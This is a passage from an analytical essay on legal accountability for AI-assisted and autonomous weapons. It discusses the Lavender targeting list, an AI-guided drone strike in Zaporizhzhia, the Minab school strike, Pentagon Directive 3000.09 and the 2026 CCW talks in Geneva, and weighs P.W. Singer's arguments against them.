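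The details come from Israeli soldiers who spoke to +972 Magazine. Lavender reportedly marked some 37,000 Palestinians, and the soldiers said the military accepted 15 to 100 expected civilian casualties in a strike. The reported error rate was 10%. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants.

Singer argued that human accountability had not changed, because "a human is ultimately behind every key decision". He pointed out that people had decided how much civilian harm to accept and had chosen to tolerate the errors. This is a stronger case for accountability than that of his careless programmer. If an army knows that one name in ten is wrong and keeps using the list, whoever approved that policy knew the risk, which brings them much closer to the recklessness that some courts have accepted.

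The reports give less support to Singer's 2009 premise about humans in the loop. In the +972 report that Bo quotes, one source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the person was male. That is not long enough to find out whether the software is wrong. If a strike killed the wrong family, a court would find that a human had approved it, but whoever set the casualty limit and accepted the error rate would have made the more important decisions.

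### The drone at the petrol station

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One hit a wall on the way and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. The drone was guided by AI and had no human pilot, Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Kateryna Bondar, an expert on military AI at a Washington think tank, said it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians.

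According to Ukrainian officials and drone experts, people programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once near it, the drone picked its exact target, probably propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognise. The drones in the attack carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. One computer was unencrypted, so they could examine its stored terrain images and the code for recognising targets.

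The evidence comes mainly from Ukraine, which is a party to the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what the computers were. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Experts also disagree about what to call the weapon. Sparrow, interviewed in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), was not convinced that it was fully autonomous, because people had chosen the station, the type of target and the moment of launch. He compared it to older weapons such as Israel's Harpy, which circles until it detects an air-defence radar and then crashes into it.

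Because of those human choices, Singer's scheme can handle the case more easily than the label "autonomous" suggests. Any reasonable person could guess that sending an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city might kill bystanders. By his test, the commander who ordered the attack is responsible, and the people who trained the drone to hit propane tanks may be too. It seems hard to hold Nvidia responsible, since it makes the computer for general use and doesn't sell it in Russia, though resellers do.

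Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, sees more of a gap. He asks who intended the deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if nobody could foresee the killing or observe the weapon. That is a problem for some weapons, but probably not for this one. Deliberately attacking a civilian object can be a war crime even if the attacker didn't mean to kill anyone in particular. A station that supplied an army might be a lawful target, but local air-defence officials say Russia was testing its drones on civilian objects. If they are right, the main wrong was the decision to attack the station, which people made before launch.

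In practice, the suspects are hard to hold accountable because they are in Russia. Meduza's report mentions no suspect or charge, and neither does Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who wrote about accountability for the attack four months later.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Bloomberg's investigation found that at least 123 children died, and a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all.

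American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that runs on Palantir software. It helped them and the Israelis hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US officials have confirmed to several news organisations that the United States was involved in the strike on the school.

The Pentagon has not published its findings, so information about the cause comes from leaks. According to a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), Bloomberg's sources blamed old intelligence, satellite images that nobody had updated in time and too much trust in AI. Erfan (2026), writing in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, adds that staffing cuts contributed. The article's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates the role of AI, which was one cause among several in the findings it describes. O'Connor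 also mentions reports that people had ignored warnings.

It is still unclear exactly what the software did. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, and the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). These accounts could both be true. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

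If Petraeus is right, the Minab strike had a human in the loop, which Singer thought would ensure accountability. Singer's scheme would begin with the officer who approved the strike, but it shouldn't end there. Someone was responsible for keeping the intelligence current, someone cut the staff, and senior commanders set a pace that made careful checking difficult. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that operators of such systems have very little time to confirm that a target is military. A commander who knew this could have foreseen that some of the targets would be wrong.

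It is less clear that anyone committed a crime. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. An officer who honestly believed the school was a military site would have a defence, but it would be much weaker if he had ignored a specific warning. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing who received the warnings and what they contained.

The Pentagon is in a better position to know. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that the Pentagon's investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. It also cited a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon may therefore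 already have much of the record that Singer wanted, from the old intelligence to the officer who approved the strike. In late November, nearly nine months after the strike, it still had not released its findings, and O'Connor's account names nobody who had been disciplined or charged.

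## Has the law fallen behind, and what did Singer want done?

Courts can only apply rules that states have agreed on, and Singer thought new weapons usually come into use before those rules exist. In 2009 he wrote that armies in the First World War dropped bombs from aeroplanes and fired gas shells before anyone had agreed on rules for using them, and that the warring sides sometimes interpreted their obligations differently. In 2010 he added the example of submarines, whose attacks on shipping caused a dispute that drew the United States into the war.

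Gas doesn't fit this account very well. At The Hague in 1899, Germany, France and other states agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders into the wind, and Germany argued that the agreement covered only shells. The rule came before the weapon, but it was worded narrowly enough for a government to evade. A treaty on robots could have the same weakness.

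### A billionfold in 25 years?

In his 2010 paper, Singer tried to quantify how far the law had fallen behind technology. The Geneva Conventions date from 1949, when the average American home cost $7,400 and the most notable invention was the 45 rpm record player. He saw little chance that governments would update the conventions soon. Under Moore's law, the power of computer chips had doubled about every 18 months for 40 years. If that continued for another 25 years, he wrote, technology would be a billion times more powerful. Even a thousandth of that improvement would make it a million times more powerful.

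The arithmetic is wrong. Doubling every 18 months gives 16.7 doublings in 25 years, which is about a 104,000-fold increase. A billionfold increase takes about 30 doublings, or 45 years. Even Singer's cautious figure of a million is about ten times the increase Moore's law would give over 25 years if the pace of doubling didn't slow.

His argument still holds after the correction, because lawmakers don't work a hundred thousand times faster than they did 25 years ago. But computing power is a poor measure of how far the law has fallen behind. The ban on killing prisoners doesn't go out of date when chips get faster. Law falls behind when people can do something that the existing rules don't settle, and this can happen without computers. A sea mine explodes when a ship touches it, with no further human decision, and states agreed on rules for such mines in 1907. One rule required anchored mines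 to become harmless if they broke loose.

Singer's point about distance is stronger. He argued that humans still make the decisions in war, but new technology changes where and when they make them. The Predator's pilots are far from the battle, and a programmer may have made the decision that mattered years before it. He thought the law concentrates on the commander on the scene and on what individuals intended.

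### Is the law "silent"?

Singer wrote in 2009 that the laws were "simply silent" on whether autonomous robots could carry lethal weapons. No treaty mentioned such robots by name, but the main treaty rules on targeting apply whatever weapon an attacker uses. These rules are in Additional Protocol I, which states adopted in 1977. It requires distinction and proportionality, bans indiscriminate attacks and obliges attackers to take precautions. The 1949 Conventions are the wrong source for targeting rules because they mainly protect people who are out of the fight or in enemy hands, such as prisoners and the wounded.

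Article 36 of the Protocol also covers future weapons. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of an autonomous drone might ask how often it mistook buses for tanks in tests, and then approve it for use at sea but not in towns.

These reviews have limits. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results. If engineers retrain the software after a review, the test results may no longer apply. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but it accepts distinction and proportionality as binding customary law and has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

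Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of military law, argued in 2013 that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. He separated the legality of a weapon from the legality of its use. A weapon is unlawful in itself if, for example, nobody can aim it at a specific military target or it causes unnecessary suffering. Autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful on either ground. Even a machine that could not tell soldiers from civilians might be lawful against tanks in a remote desert with no civilians, but a commander who released it in a town would break the ordinary rules on targeting.

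Singer was closer to this view than the word "silent" suggests. In the same essay he wrote that autonomous robots must obey the existing laws of war. In the *Interview with Peter W. Singer* he said that the legality of a strike usually depends on the act, not the technology. He pointed out that people who object to a strike by a Reaper drone would not be satisfied if an F-16 had carried it out. His statements are consistent if "silent" means only that no specific rule covers whether a machine may decide to kill. But when no treaty bans a weapon, armies may generally use it within the ordinary rules, even if no treaty names it, as with the F-16.

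Schmitt's argument seems right, but it leaves unclear when an attack begins. Article 57 of the Protocol places the duty to check targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and requires attackers to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. If a drone patrols for six hours and selects a target in the fifth, the attack could be said to begin at launch or when the drone dives. If it began at launch, the commander had to judge proportionality without knowing who would be near the target. If it began with the dive, no person was deciding anything at that point. And nobody can call off a drone that has no antenna, like those Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia. The law applies to all these cases, but lawyers can reasonably disagree about what it requires.

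### A ban, or limits on the machines

In 2009, Singer advised states to either ban armed autonomous robots soon or start developing legal answers. He thought states might eventually ban the robots as they had banned chemical weapons, "for no other reason than the world doesn't want them around". Or they might ban only certain types, such as robots without metal, which terrorists could use because they would be hard to detect.

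Singer expected resistance. Steven Metz of the US Army War College told him that many people see international law as a form of asymmetric warfare that constrains America. Singer replied that armies which respect the law tend to win. His 2010 example was Anbar province in Iraq, where al-Qaeda's violence drove local tribes to side with the Americans. The example is plausible, but it is a single case, and Singer extended the claim to 5,000 years of war.

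If states went ahead with autonomous robots, Singer wanted two limits on the machines, as well as holding people accountable. One was that a robot should use only non-lethal weapons on its own. It could carry lethal ones, but its software should let only a human authorise their use. He reasoned that nobody could easily guarantee that a robot would tell civilians from soldiers.

This is a sensible rule for a robot in a crowded street, but it would also forbid some lawful and useful weapons. Many warships carry guns, such as the American Phalanx, that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, because a sailor might react too late. The rule would also stop a robot from firing at a T-80 tank in an empty desert, the case where Singer's checklist works best. A ban on autonomous attacks in places where civilians are likely to be present would address most of his worry and forbid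 fewer useful weapons. Non-lethal weapons can also do harm, as Singer recognised when he imagined a video of a robot tasering a six-year-old.

Singer's other limit was that a robot's self-defence should never override other ethical duties. He said the Pentagon had already argued that its drones had an inherent right to defend themselves, even by firing first at an anti-aircraft radar that had locked on to them, and he saw some logic in this.

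This limit is easier to justify. A pilot who fires at a radar may be saving his own life, while a drone that does so protects only property. In a war, an enemy radar is normally a lawful target, so the claimed right of self-defense adds little. It matters most in peacetime, when a drone near a tense border might kill a radar crew and start a war. The case is harder when a robot is protecting soldiers beside it, but then the argument rests on the soldiers' right to defend themselves.

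### The Pentagon's rule

The Pentagon issued a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Under the 2023 version, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a human in the loop, because a commander could exercise judgment by choosing the area, the type of target and the length of the mission, and then let the weapon select individual targets.

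The directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including supervised defences against missile attacks on bases and ships, and autonomous systems that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The Pentagon therefore treats non-lethal autonomy more leniently, as Singer wanted, but it requires only more approvals for lethal autonomy. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, though not the legal review, for an urgent military need. Because the directive is departmental policy, not a statute, the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

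### What states decided in Geneva

Countries discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it covers. Members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. In 2023 they asked an expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025). The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations meeting transcript.

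According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞 that draws on the official documents, the experts agreed that states should keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, area and time of operation, and be able to stop them where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much. The experts also agreed that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, which is close to what Singer asked for in 2009.

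Their definition leaves out weapons whose users choose the specific target and when to attack it. This could cause disputes over cases like Zaporizhzhia, where people chose the petrol station but software apparently chose what to hit there.

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and had to decide what the experts should do next. The United States argued that a non-binding document would be easier to update and that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a new protocol within a year. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, proposed allowing two years.

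| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven countries | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Final decision | "Instrument" of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on the laws of war and favours a treaty, described the conference's last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Under the draft at about two in the morning on 21 November, the experts were to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all three words. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. The conference's final document records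 that the members could not even adopt an agenda, but it doesn't name the countries that objected.

Under the final decision, the experts will write an instrument that explains how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states can put those laws into practice. They will also consider whether the law needs further development and recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. This goes slightly further than the old mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. But the experts must decide by consensus, so the countries that resisted a binding treaty in November can resist it again. The experts' next meeting begins on 1 March 2027.

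### Are the weapons too useful to ban?

By then Singer had long been sceptical of bans. In 2012 he questioned how much effort humanitarian groups had put into opposing blinding lasers, which had done little harm compared with other weapons. In the 2024 Defense One article, he wrote that the attempt to ban killer robots in advance had failed because "the tech is just too darn useful". He still wanted legal frameworks, but now he wanted them to govern how armies use AI.

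The laser example can also support the campaigners. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in war, and 111 countries had joined the protocol by May 2026. The ban may be one reason the weapons did so little harm. Landmines support Singer more clearly. Armies found anti-personnel mines useful, which didn't prevent a treaty banning them in 1997 but did limit who joined and who stayed. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave because they feared Russia.

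The votes on autonomous weapons show a similar divide. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee to urge CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China was one of nine that abstained. Halfway through the Geneva conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

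Campaigners draw a different lesson than Singer does. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, blamed the consensus rule for overriding the majority. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, said that armies were already using the technology and that delay put civilians at risk. On this view, rules are more urgent because the weapons are useful. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks rules are pointless, but it leaves open how to persuade the states that want the weapons.

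The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a narrower proposal, which is to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose behaviour users can't predict, and to restrict the rest. On 3 December, the ICRC's blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call to ban anti-personnel systems. This approach would still allow guns that shoot down missiles, and probably some weapons that attack tanks, so it avoids much of the objection to Singer's non-lethal rule. But infantry are among the most common targets in war, and some armies will want autonomous weapons against them too. The ICRC also noted that a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support among the experts but was not included in their report.

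Løvold concludes that supporters of a treaty will now have to work outside the CCW, where no single country could block them. But a treaty binds only the countries that join it. 日本時事新聞 points out that if Japan joined one without its neighbours, it would have to limit its weapons while Russia, China and North Korea would not.
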